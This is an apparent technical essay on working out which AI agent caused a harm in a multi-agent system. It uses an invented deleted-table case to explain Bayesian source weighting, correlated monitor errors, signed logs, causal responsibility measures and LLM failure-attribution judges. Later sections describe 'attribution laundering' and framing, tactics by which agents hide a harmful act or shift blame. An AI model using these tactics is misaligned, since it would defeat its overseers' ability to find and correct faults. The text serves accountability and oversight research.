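Bayes' rule combines how probable each history was before the observations with how well it predicts them:

probability of a history = prior × likelihood ÷ the sum of prior × likelihood over all histories.

The prior is the probability of a history before considering the observations, and the likelihood is the probability of getting these observations if that history is true. All the figures for the deleted table are invented.

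In this example, A and B are the only candidates, each with a prior of 0.5. The harness log is right 95% of the time, the monitor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If A sent the command, the log is right and the monitor wrong, which has a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If B sent it, the likelihood is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The equal priors cancel, so A's probability is 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.04) = 0.83.

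If the log is right only 70% of the time, the likelihoods are 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 for A and 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for B. A's probability falls to 0.37, and B becomes the more likely sender. Both calculations use the same observations, so an investigator who has no idea how often the harness log is wrong can't tell from them which worker is the more likely sender.

Now suppose that an outsider may have used the credential, with a prior of 0.10, leaving 0.45 each for A and B. If it was the outsider, suppose that the log and the monitor were each equally likely to name A or B. The three products are:

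- A: 0.45 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.0855
- B: 0.45 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0180
- Outsider: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0250

Dividing each by their sum, 0.1285, gives 0.67 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.19 for the outsider. A is still 4.75 times as likely as B, but allowing for an outsider makes both less likely than before. The outsider is also more likely than B, even though two sources must be wrong if the outsider was the sender. This is because a log that is right 95% of the time seldom confuses A with B, but if it could name only those two, it was certain to be wrong when the sender was neither.

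A's denial counts in A's favor only to the extent that A would be more likely to deny the deletion if innocent than if guilty. If A would deny it 99% of the time when innocent and 60% of the time when guilty, the denial multiplies the odds that A is innocent by 1.65.

| Assumptions | A | B | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log right 95% of the time, no outsider | 0.83 | 0.17 | Excluded |
| Log right 70% of the time, no outsider | 0.37 | 0.63 | Excluded |
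| Log right 95% of the time, outsider possible | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| The same, with A's denial included | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The priors and the reliability figures matter more than the arithmetic. Error rates measured on other tasks, such as those described earlier, are a poor substitute for testing the company's own system. The company could have A and B delete test tables, note which worker sent each command, and count how often the log and the monitor identify the right one. If plausible figures give very different results, the investigator should report the whole range. The probability required before naming A depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

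### Sources that share their errors

Multiplying 0.95 by 0.20 assumes that the monitor is equally likely to be wrong whether the log is right or wrong. This assumption is doubtful if the monitor reads the log it is supposed to check.

Take 1,000 test deletions, with the log right in 950 and the monitor right in 800. These totals don't determine how often the two are wrong together:

| How the monitor behaves when the log is wrong | Only the log is right | Only the monitor is right | Chance that the log is right when they disagree | Chance that both are right when they agree |
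|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the log | 190 | 40 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Repeats 45 of the log's 50 errors | 155 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the investigator should trust the log much more when the monitor disagrees, because the monitor rarely catches a real mistake. Agreement is more dangerous because, if both sources name A, the calculation that assumes independence gives about a 1% chance of error, but the true figure is about 5%, no better than the log alone.

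Shared errors can also change which agent seems responsible. Suppose the company runs three monitors, each right 80% of the time, and all three name B. If their errors are independent, the likelihoods are 0.95 × 0.20³ = 0.0076 for A and 0.05 × 0.80³ = 0.0256 for B. With no outsider, A's probability is 0.23. But if the monitors are copies of one model with the same prompt and always give the same answer, the second and third add no evidence, and A's probability stays at 0.83.

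Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how much independent information the nine votes contained by

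effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had been independent, a majority vote among judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, compared with less than one expected under independence. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. In two further sets of items, the majority did worse than the best judge. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they could use the correct answers.

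Some of this correlation may come from the task. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some "errors" are minority opinions about ambiguous sentences. Judging who sent a command is a different task, and newer models' errors may be correlated to a different degree, so the size of the effect can't be applied to the case of the deleted table. The correlation is still strong evidence against treating monitors as independent just because different companies built their models.

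If the three monitors' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the monitors would be equivalent to 1.68 independent votes. A rough correction is to count their evidence 1.68 times instead of three, which puts A's probability at about 0.65. A better method is to test the monitors together and count how often they make the same mistake.

### Majority voting

The result of a majority vote depends on what counts as a vote, though voting seems to avoid the need for reliability figures. In the example, the harness log counts as a vote for A, the monitor as a vote for B, and the database log as a vote for neither. If A's denial also counts as a vote for B, B wins by two to one; otherwise the vote is tied. If three monitors identify B instead of one, B wins by at least three to one, even if the monitors are copies of each other.

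With equal priors, a vote picks the same candidate as Bayes' rule when the sources are independent, equally reliable and right more often than not. Here the sources differ in reliability and may not be independent. The denial is also just as consistent with an outsider having acted, so it isn't really a vote for B. The result of the vote also depends on how many monitors the company happened to install.

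A vote can also hide a source's uncertainty. Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had three language models read security advisories and fill in a form, which a fixed policy used to decide how urgently to install a patch. In one case, two models entered "confirmed" for whether attackers could exploit the flaw, and the third entered "unknown". Under the majority entry, the policy required an immediate patch. The correct response was to hold off, because the evidence in the advisory conflicted.

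Their alternative is to record the disagreement and act only if every way of resolving it leads to the same action. They compared several rules on the same 36 cases, including 12 in which the system should have held off:

| Rule for combining the reports | Wrongly acted, out of 12 | Reached a decision, out of the other 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the disagreement | 0 | 17 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 20 |
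| Latest report replaces earlier ones | 2–4, depending on the order | 19–22 |
| A definite answer overrides "unknown" | 6 | 21 |

Keeping the disagreement and taking a vote differed by only one wrong action and three extra decisions, so the experiment is too small to show how often majority voting fails. The rule that ignores "unknown" did clearly worse. Applying it in an incident would be like disregarding the database log because it doesn't name a worker.

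The approach is useful for the deleted table because some repairs are right under all three histories. Whether A, B or an outsider sent the command, the company should restore the table and replace the shared credential with separate ones. Suspending A makes sense only if A sent it. However, the list of possible histories must include the true one. An investigator who leaves out the outsider might decide to keep the shared credential while testing A and B, and the outsider could use it again.

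### When a contradiction is proof

Some conflicts can be resolved without estimating probabilities, because a source has contradicted itself in a way that no correct source could. Research on Byzantine fault-tolerant (BFT) protocols makes this precise. In these protocols, computers called replicas vote on each change to a shared record and can reach agreement even if a limited number of them behave arbitrarily.

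A common design has 3t + 1 replicas and tolerates t faulty ones. A change becomes final when 2t + 1 replicas, called a quorum, vote for it. If t = 1, there are four replicas and a quorum is three. Any two quorums must then share at least

(2t + 1) + (2t + 1) − (3t + 1) = t + 1

members, which is two of the four.

Suppose replicas 1, 2 and 3 sign votes to keep a table, while 2, 3 and 4 sign votes in the same round to delete it. A correct replica votes only once per round, so 2 and 3 are faulty. Anyone with the replicas' public keys can check the signatures and reach the same conclusion, without trusting a witness or knowing how reliable the replicas usually are.

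*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines when such proof is available. For a signed version of the well-known protocol PBFT, it proves that whenever two honest replicas accept conflicting values, the messages can be used to identify at least t + 1 culprits, provided that no more than 2t replicas are faulty. With four replicas, the guarantee holds for two faulty ones but not for three.

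Votes in different rounds are harder to judge, because an honest replica may change its vote if it receives evidence that enough others weren't committed to the earlier value. To prove a fault, an investigator needs to know what evidence the replica relied on. Sheng and colleagues compared three versions of another protocol, HotStuff, that differ only in what each vote includes about this evidence. If the vote includes the evidence's round number, the records of one honest replica are enough to expose t + 1 culprits. If it includes only a hash of the evidence, the investigator may need records from t + 1 honest replicas. If it includes neither, the messages can expose at most one culprit. All three versions are equally secure in normal operation, so the difference would go unnoticed until someone needed to prove a fault.

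The same principle could apply to C's approvals. Suppose C must give one final answer to each request, and it signs both "approved" and "rejected" for request 17. The two messages prove that C, or someone with C's key, broke the rule. If they didn't include the request number, C could claim that the answers were about different requests. The messages don't prove bad intent, since a software error could also make C answer twice.

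The conflict at 14:02 doesn't provide this kind of proof, because the harness log and the monitor contradict each other but neither contradicts itself. Even with signed entries from both, we could prove only that at least one was wrong.

### Why an authenticated message may prove nothing to others

Some systems protect messages with a message authentication code (MAC), which is faster than a signature. The sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to calculate a short code from the message. The receiver can check the code and be confident that the message came from the sender. But the receiver has the same key and could have made the code too, so the code doesn't prove to anyone else who sent the message.

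Sheng and colleagues show that in a version of PBFT whose votes carry MACs, it can be impossible to prove any replica guilty, even with the records of every honest replica. Suppose there are four replicas, P, Q, R and X, and two conflicting values have both been accepted. In one possible world, P and X are faulty and have forged votes from R. In another, Q and R are faulty and have forged votes from X. The faulty replicas can arrange for the investigator to receive the same messages in both worlds. Any evidence against a faulty replica in one world would therefore count equally against it in the other, where it is innocent.

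If B authenticates its requests to the harness with a MAC, the harness can be sure that a request came from B. But a customer who lost data can't rule out that the harness created the request itself. If B instead signed its requests with a key that only B holds, the customer could check them without trusting the harness.

### Exposing an agent and suspecting it

An agent may also fail to produce any record. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system for holding computers in a network accountable, treats this differently from a contradiction. It classes a computer as *exposed* if another has proof that the computer broke the protocol, and as *suspected* if the computer hasn't answered a message or a request for its log. A suspected computer can clear itself by answering, but an exposed one can't, because the proof remains valid.

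PeerReview distinguishes suspecting a node from exposing it because a slow network can make a correct node look silent. It guarantees that correct nodes never expose another correct node or suspect one forever. If a node permanently ignores messages from correct nodes, every correct node eventually suspects it.

Each node keeps a hash chain of the messages it has sent and received, and regularly signs the latest hash. Other nodes, called witnesses, collect these signed hashes and ask for the log entries between them. Suppose B keeps two logs, and shows C the one that includes the deletion and P the one that omits it. Each log looks normal on its own, but B has signed hashes that can't belong to the same chain. Once a witness has both hashes, B must produce a single log that contains them, which it can't do. B is exposed if it returns a wrong log, and remains suspected if it stops answering.

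If B doesn't respond when the investigator asks for its log of 14:02, the investigator should treat B only as suspected, because B may have crashed or the harness may have shut it down when its job ended. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that correct nodes stop communicating with a suspected node until it answers. Similarly, the company could withhold B's database access until someone recovers the log, without treating the silence as proof that B deleted the table.

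PeerReview finds faults mainly by having a witness run a correct copy of the node's software on the logged inputs and compare the outputs with the log. This method is harder to use with language models because it requires deterministic software, which always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a different command on a second run wouldn't prove that B's log was false. The method is better suited to the deterministic parts of the system, such as a gate that applies written rules. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) adapts PeerReview's signed, chained logs to language-model agents and adds a promise, a reserve of money and a payout.

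PeerReview also can't verify that a node reported its outside inputs truthfully. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Similarly, B's log could contain a catalogue entry marking the customer table as obsolete when the catalogue never contained that entry, and every hash and signature would still be valid. To detect this, the investigator would have to check the catalogue's own records.

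## From who acted to who caused the outcome

Suppose the investigator recovers records showing that B sent the deletion command and that P's instruction named the live table. B is then the executor, but the company still has to work out whose conduct caused the loss.

Under the but-for test, which courts use, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The customer table would have survived if P had named the old copy or if B hadn't sent the command, so P's instruction and B's command were both causes. That answer is sensible, but some small changes to the story make the test fail.

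### Where the but-for test breaks down

Suppose a database clean-up at 14:02 deletes every table that at least one worker has marked as obsolete, and both A and B have marked the customer table. Either mark alone would have been enough to delete it, so by the but-for test neither mark caused the loss, even though the table would have survived if no one had marked it.

In another version, A's deletion command arrives at 14:02:07, and B's arrives at 14:02:08 and fails because the table is already gone. Without A's command, B's would have deleted the table. The but-for test therefore fails to identify A as a cause, even though A's command deleted the table. Philosophers call this kind of case preemption.

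A failure to act raises a different problem. Suppose the harness runs a deletion unless C rejects it within a minute, and C never answers. The table would have survived if C had rejected the command, so C's silence passes the but-for test. But an investigator who tests only logged actions will never consider C, because the log has no entry for its silence. If the investigator counts absences as possible causes, too many will pass the test. For example, the table would also have survived if A had happened to notice the command and warned someone.

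The difference between A and C is that reviewing deletions was C's job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this principle to software checks, arguing that a verifier nobody assigned to a check should not "inherit responsibility merely because it could have caught the error". Causation alone doesn't distinguish A from C, so an investigator also needs a list of each agent's duties.

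### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Computer scientists have tried to repair the but-for test by allowing the investigator to hold some facts fixed while changing others. The version that most work on agents now uses comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. It starts with a model, which is a list of variables and an equation for each one. For the two deletion commands, the variables are:

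- sendA and sendB, which are 1 if that worker sends a deletion command
- delA and delB, which are 1 if that worker's command deletes the table
- lost, which is 1 if the table is gone

The equations are delA = sendA, delB = sendB × (1 − delA), and lost = max(delA, delB). The second means that B's command deletes the table only if A's hasn't already. In the actual run, every variable was 1 except delB, which was 0.

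X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is a set of variables W such that, with W held at its actual values w, changing X to some other value x′ prevents φ. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where M is the model and u stands for the background conditions.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

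X can be a single variable or several together. If W is empty and X is a single variable, the second condition is the but-for test.

If sendA is set to 0 and delB is held at its actual value of 0, then delA is 0 and the table survives, so A's command was a cause. If sendB is set to 0 instead, A's command still deletes the table, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that, so B's command was not a cause.

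The result is different for the two marks, where lost = max(markA, markB). Changing markA while markB stays at 1 doesn't save the table, but changing both does. The cause is therefore the pair, and each mark is part of a cause. Earlier versions of the definition let the investigator suppose that B had not marked the table, which made A's mark a cause by itself. Halpern removed that option, partly because it gave poor answers in other cases. He notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under the modified definition.

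The answer depends on the variables in the model. Without delA and delB, the two commands would look like the two marks, and B would share responsibility for a deletion that its command never carried out. The investigator needs evidence for these extra variables, such as the database's error message for B's command.

Who caused the outcome also depends on the definition of causation, and Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested Halpern's modified definition on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, and found that it often violated two properties that the paper proposes for agents acting in sequence. Correcting the violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change was between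 50% and 112%, depending on the attribution method.

### The degree of responsibility

Calling each mark "part of a cause" doesn't indicate how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1 ÷ (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the act. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

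For the two marks, k is 1 because A's mark becomes decisive once B's is absent, so each worker has a degree of 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2.

These degrees are not shares, so they needn't add up to 1. When P names the wrong table and B deletes it, k is 0 for both, so each has a degree of 1. A's command, which overtook B's, has a degree of only 1/2 even though it alone deleted the table, because the loss depends on A only if the investigator supposes that B sent nothing. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the degree in such cases depends on which alternatives the model treats as allowable.

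Sardianos and colleagues, in their HANSARD design, conclude that the formula doesn't work under Halpern's modified definition, because k counts facts changed from their actual values and the modified definition holds W only at actual values. They instead report the number of agents whose conduct had to be held fixed. Du and Chen replace the formula with 1 ÷ (|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of variables in the cause and |W| the number held fixed. For the two marks this gives 1 ÷ (2 + 0) = 1/2, and for A's overtaking command 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2, the same as before. The objection is correct about the original formula, but the replacement serves the same purpose in these cases.

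Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, and define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility given the agent's information before it acted. Suppose, for illustration, that B's information gave a 5% chance that the name in P's instruction referred to the live table. B's degree of responsibility for the loss is 1, but its degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. If B should have looked the name up in the catalogue, and the catalogue listed the table as live, the relevant probability is close to 1 and so is the degree of blame.

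### Replaying the episode

Nobody has reliable equations for a language model, so an investigator can't calculate what B would have done with a different instruction, but can replay the episode instead. To allow this, Sardianos and colleagues would record the model version, the random seed, the sampling settings and every tool's response. The replay then uses the recorded responses and doesn't touch the real database.

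The effect of removing an act or an agent X is

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm with X removed),

with both probabilities estimated from repeated replays. Suppose the table disappears in 980 of 1,000 replays with P's original instruction, and in 30 of 1,000 with the correct name (invented figures). The effect of the wrong name is 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95.

A replay can leave the other agents free to react or hold them to what they did. Suppose the investigator removes A's command. If B is left free, its command deletes the table a second later, and the measured effect is zero. If B's command is held to its actual result, which was failure, the table survives. The first replay is a but-for test, and the second follows Halpern's definition. HANSARD would count X as a cause only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the effect exceeds a threshold stated in the finding. The search covers only a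 limited number of fixed events, so failing to find a cause doesn't clear the agent.

To test the conduct in question, an investigator should also replay the run with the right table name in place of the wrong one, rather than with P removed. If P is removed, B receives no job and nothing happens, so by that test a planner would count as a cause of almost everything its team does.

Du and Chen distinguish replays that reproduce a run exactly from those that only estimate an effect. Exact replay requires fixed model weights, seeds and tool versions, and even then the server must run one replay at a time, because processing several together can change the rounding of calculations and hence the output. For models that a provider hosts, their method reports a cause only if the measured fall in risk is at least

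δ + 2ε, with ε = √(ln(4/α) ÷ 2n),

where δ is the smallest effect that counts, α is the accepted chance of a false report and n is the number of replays of each version. With α at 5% and 100 replays, the margin 2ε is about 0.30. With 1,000 replays it is about 0.09. A large effect such as P's wrong name would show up with either number, but a minor contribution would need thousands of runs.

A successful replay supports an explanation but does not prove it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns about retries in particular, because the world may change between attempts. If B tried the deletion twice and the table was in use only the first time, the records must show the two attempts separately.

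### Shapley values and the synergy residual

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is the most common way to divide an outcome into shares. Remove the agents one at a time and credit each with the change that its removal makes. Then average over every possible order:

φᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of agents removed before agent i. With the two marks, removing the first worker changes nothing and removing the second saves the table. Each worker comes second in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

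When P gives the wrong name and B acts on it, removing either agent saves the table, and then removing the other adds nothing. The values are again 1/2 each. Shares that add up to a fixed total suit an insurer splitting a bill, but here they don't show whether each agent could have prevented the loss alone.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values because an agent's share of responsibility never falls when its influence rises. However, *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that agents who contribute more to a task may then receive more of the blame. *FunnelAudit* (2026), which traces why recommender systems show particular items, argues that Shapley values can't establish responsibility for a single incident, because the average includes changes measured in imagined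 situations where the actual outcome never occurred. Even so, for items that the system did show, the component with the highest Shapley score was a responsible one in 96% to 100% of incidents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) concludes that no method is best overall, because the desirable properties conflict.

HANSARD adds a measure of how far the agents' joint effect exceeds their separate effects. Sardianos and colleagues call it the synergy residual:

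residual = [v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent alone)] ÷ v(all agents).

For the two marks, removing either worker alone has no effect, but removing both saves the table, so the residual is (1 − 0 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. For P and B in series, removing either one alone saves the table, so the residual is (1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 1 = −1.

| Measure | Two redundant workers | Two agents in series |
|---|---|---|
| But-for effect of each | 0 | 1 |
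| Degree of responsibility of each | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Synergy residual | 1 | −1 |

### Hiding an act among interchangeable agents

An attacker who has taken control of A and B can exploit the zeros in the first row to get rid of the customer table without leaving a culprit. If both workers mark it, each can truthfully say that the table would have disappeared anyway. Sardianos and colleagues call this attribution laundering. With ten compromised workers instead of two, each one's degree of responsibility falls to 1/10, but the residual stays at 1, which still indicates that the group was decisive.

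The residual works less well for mixed arrangements, which Sardianos and colleagues list as an unstudied problem. Suppose the clean-up also needs C's approval. Removing C alone saves the table, so the residual for A, B and C is (1 − 0 − 0 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0. A team with one culprit and two bystanders would also score 0. An investigator could avoid this by calculating the residual separately for workers with the same role, which gives 1 for A and B.

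The measure also misses some harms that arise from a combination of actions. In the earlier case of diffuse causation, A redirected the website, B deleted the idle table and C approved. Removing any one of these actions would have saved the table, so the residual is 1 − 3 = −2. The measure misses this harm because it detects redundancy, and none of the three actions was redundant.

Redundancy is often innocent, too, because many companies run duplicate agents so that work continues if one fails. To detect laundering during operation, HANSARD would flag any important action that several interchangeable agents support and no single agent could stop, but Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary backup systems have the same structure. A high residual is a reason to investigate the group and whoever instructed it, but it doesn't show that anyone intended to hide.

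### Did it arrive, did it matter, was it a breach?

None of these measures shows whether an agent did anything wrong. B has a degree of 1 for the deletion even if it followed every rule and P alone made a mistake. *Audita*, the system whose signed records an earlier section described, therefore combines causation with duties. Du and Chen apply three tests to each agent:

1. Did the effect of its act reach the outcome? *Audita* drops commands that never took effect.
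2. Did the act make a difference? *Audita* grades the remaining acts by their degree of responsibility, using Halpern's modified definition, and checks each proposed cause by replay.
3. Did the agent breach a duty that someone had declared?

*Audita* finds an agent culpable only if it was a cause of the outcome and breached a duty. A failure to act counts as a possible cause only where a duty required the act, which rules out the many other things that agents didn't do. The structure follows the law of negligence, which requires a duty, a breach, causation and harm.

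Suppose the company has declared that P must check table names against the catalogue, that workers must ask C before deleting or marking a table, and that C must answer within a minute. The table shows how the tests apply to the main agents in each version of the incident.

| Version | Agent | Effect arrived? | Degree | Breach? | Culpable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P gives the wrong name, C approves, B deletes | P | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
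| | B and C | Yes | 1 each | No | No |
| A and B both mark the table without asking | A and B | Yes | 1/2 each | Yes | Yes |
| A's command overtakes B's, and neither asked | A | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| | B | No | 0 | Yes | No |
| B asks, C never answers, the deletion runs | C | Yes, by its absence | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| | B | Yes | 1 | No | No |

The first test removes B's failed command before the grading starts, so A's degree in the third version is now 1 instead of 1/2, which fits the facts better. The verdict still lists B as having broken a rule, which gives the company a reason to repair B even though it caused no loss. *Audita* also marks agents that faithfully passed on someone else's content, so that B in the first version doesn't look like the origin of the error.

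Each agent receives the highest degree of any cause its messages belong to. Therefore, an agent can't reduce its responsibility by splitting one command into several messages.

### Framing and honest mistakes

The duty test matters most when an agent tries to shift blame. In the attack described earlier, an insider does harm only when an innocent agent's message is present, which makes the innocent agent a genuine cause. Du and Chen also describe a subtler method. Suppose A and B were both due to mark the customer table for deletion, and either mark was enough to delete it. If A leaves out its mark, the deletion depends on B alone. B's degree then rises to 1, although the table would have been deleted whether or not A marked it.

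Du and Chen prove that neither method can make a compliant agent culpable. A finding of breach must rest on the accused agent's own verified messages or its failure to send a required one, not on what anyone else says about it. They also prove that if the company has declared how each agent normally behaves, *Audita* can identify which departures from that behaviour made the innocent agent decisive, and grade the framer with the same formula. In the example, if A's missing mark were restored, the loss would no longer depend on B.

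Someone could try to misuse this second analysis by making a harmless departure look like the framing. In 330 simulated attempts, *Audita* never found the scapegoat culpable and always named the true attacker. The attacks came from the theorems, so these trials mainly confirm that the software behaves as the proofs predict. The proofs also assume that agents influence each other only through recorded messages and that nobody steals a key. Under a related theorem, destroying evidence can make a guilty agent's role uncertain but can't get that agent certified as innocent.

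As long as honest mistakes are possible, an auditor that works only from records also cannot both catch every wrong answer that caused harm and clear every agent that did its duty. Suppose B makes all the required checks, reasons carefully and still concludes that the live table is the old copy. To catch the harmful error, the auditor would have to condemn B even though it did its duty. Du and Chen also show that catching every harmful error while sparing every correct answer would require the auditor to determine the right answer itself. An auditor can certify from the record that B kept to its duties, but not that B was right.

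### Two tests of *Audita*

Du and Chen tested the method on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner set up each problem, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers under a declared rule, and a verifier checked the result. They introduced faults into some runs and generated three sets of 480 cases. They measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the true ones, with 0 meaning an exact match.

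| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| *Audita* without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| *Audita* with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| *Audita* without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The "true" degrees of responsibility came from Chockler and Halpern's formula combined with the declared duties. *Audita* implements the same theory, so the scores measure how well each method reproduces it. Under that theory, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 138 of the 145 failures, so a judge that names one culprit was bound to score badly. The choice of reference also explains why seeing the correct answers didn't help. With the answers, *Audita* treated honest mistakes as breaches, but the reference did not.

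Shapley values make a fairer comparison because they can also divide responsibility. The gap between them and *Audita* is much smaller, and with the weakest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley values had the lower error (0.041 against 0.111). Removing the duties raised *Audita*'s error to 0.408, the same as for a simple but-for test, and this may be the most informative result. In these teams, nearly all of *Audita*'s advantage came from knowing what each agent was supposed to do.

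The second test, CulpaBench, simulates accidents in a facility with several robots. *Audita* made no errors on any of the test's five main structures. The table shows the other methods' results, with the judge reading each record in a single pass.

| Structure | Judge | One message removed | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient commands | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Same record, but one command had no effect | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
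| A command halted before it took effect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| A required halt that nobody issued | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| An error passed down a chain | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The first two structures have identical transcripts and differ only in whether the second command physically moved anything. No method that reads only the transcript can be right about both, which is a reason to record effects as well as messages. The judges also had difficulty with failures to act. In 74 further incidents, a robot started unexpectedly because an agent had not issued a required halt. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the researchers offered the agent that had failed to issue the halt as a candidate.

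*Audita*'s perfect score needs the same caution as before. A separate program calculated the correct answers by rerunning the simulated facility. It shared no code with *Audita* but used the same theory of responsibility, so the agreement shows that *Audita* applies the theory correctly without testing whether the theory itself is right.

The accidents are also only partly realistic. Du and Chen based the structures on 42 public records of robot accidents, of which 11 involved a missing safeguard and only one involved an error passed down a chain. None involved two independently sufficient acts, so that case comes from law and philosophy. A single repair chosen from *Audita*'s verdict prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as a random repair of the same size, a result that depends less on the theory. Random choice is a weak baseline, but most companies want causal attribution mainly to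 prevent the next accident.

### Objections and replies

Replay may be impossible with a hosted model. The provider can change the model without notice and may not expose its random seeds, so the agent in the replay may no longer be the one that acted. Statistical replay helps only if the model is still similar to the original. Du and Chen would report how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones, and Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim if the effect can't be estimated. Attribution suffers considerably without replay. On 184 stored logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of *Audita* identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than language-model judges did.

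But part of a causal chain often involves no model. The company can run B's exact command on a copy of the database to test whether it deletes the live table. Only the step from P's instruction to B's command requires rerunning a model, and an investigator can state that this link is less certain than the other. A company that expects disputes could also give its riskiest jobs to models it runs itself.

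The need to declare duties beforehand is a more serious limitation. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A company could write duties that always favour its own planner. But the verdict has to include the standard it used, so a customer or a court can see the choice and dispute it. Writing the duties after a loss would be worse, because everyone would know which rule would have prevented the loss.

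Formal measures also don't reliably match human judgement. Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment by Saxena and colleagues, *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (August 2026), which compared formal models of causal attribution with people's judgements and found that no measure matched those judgements consistently. A court may therefore not accept a calculated degree of responsibility, such as 1/2.

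Human judgement isn't a stable standard either. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked people about cases in which a human tells an AI to hack bank accounts, or an AI tells a human to. Participants considered the human more of a cause in either role when the AI had little agency, but considered whoever did the hacking more of a cause when the AI had a medium level of agency. People may have good reasons for treating humans and AI systems differently, but their intuitions about blame are a poor guide to what would prevent another loss, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to repair P or B.

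Both research groups intend their results to be used as evidence in court and leave the verdict to people. In the two-marks case, the investigator could report that the table still disappeared when either mark alone was removed, but survived when both were removed. A judge can use that finding without accepting any formula for responsibility.

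## Using language models to find the responsible agent

Replaying an episode takes recorded settings and sometimes thousands of runs. A method that needs much less computation is to give a language model the transcript of a failed run and ask which agent was responsible and at which step the run went wrong. Researchers call this automated failure attribution. They score the model, known as the judge, by how often it names the right agent (agent accuracy) and the right step (step accuracy). High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because an agent usually acts several times in a run. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

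In these tests, the transcript normally labels every step with the agent that took it, so the judge only has to identify whose step mattered, which is causal attribution. Causal attribution doesn't resolve the original dispute over the deleted table, because a judge reading the harness log would find A's name beside the deletion command and couldn't tell whether the label was wrong. For most of this section, we assume that better records have already shown that B sent the command.

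### What counts as the decisive step

Suppose the run had four steps:

1. P tells B to delete the live customer table, having meant the old copy.
2. B asks C to approve the deletion.
3. C, whose job is to check table names, approves it.
4. B sends the command.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. By this definition, the decisive step is P's instruction.

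*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. The decisive step is therefore C's approval if B acts on every approval. If B might have noticed the problem and stopped, failure became inevitable only when B sent the command.

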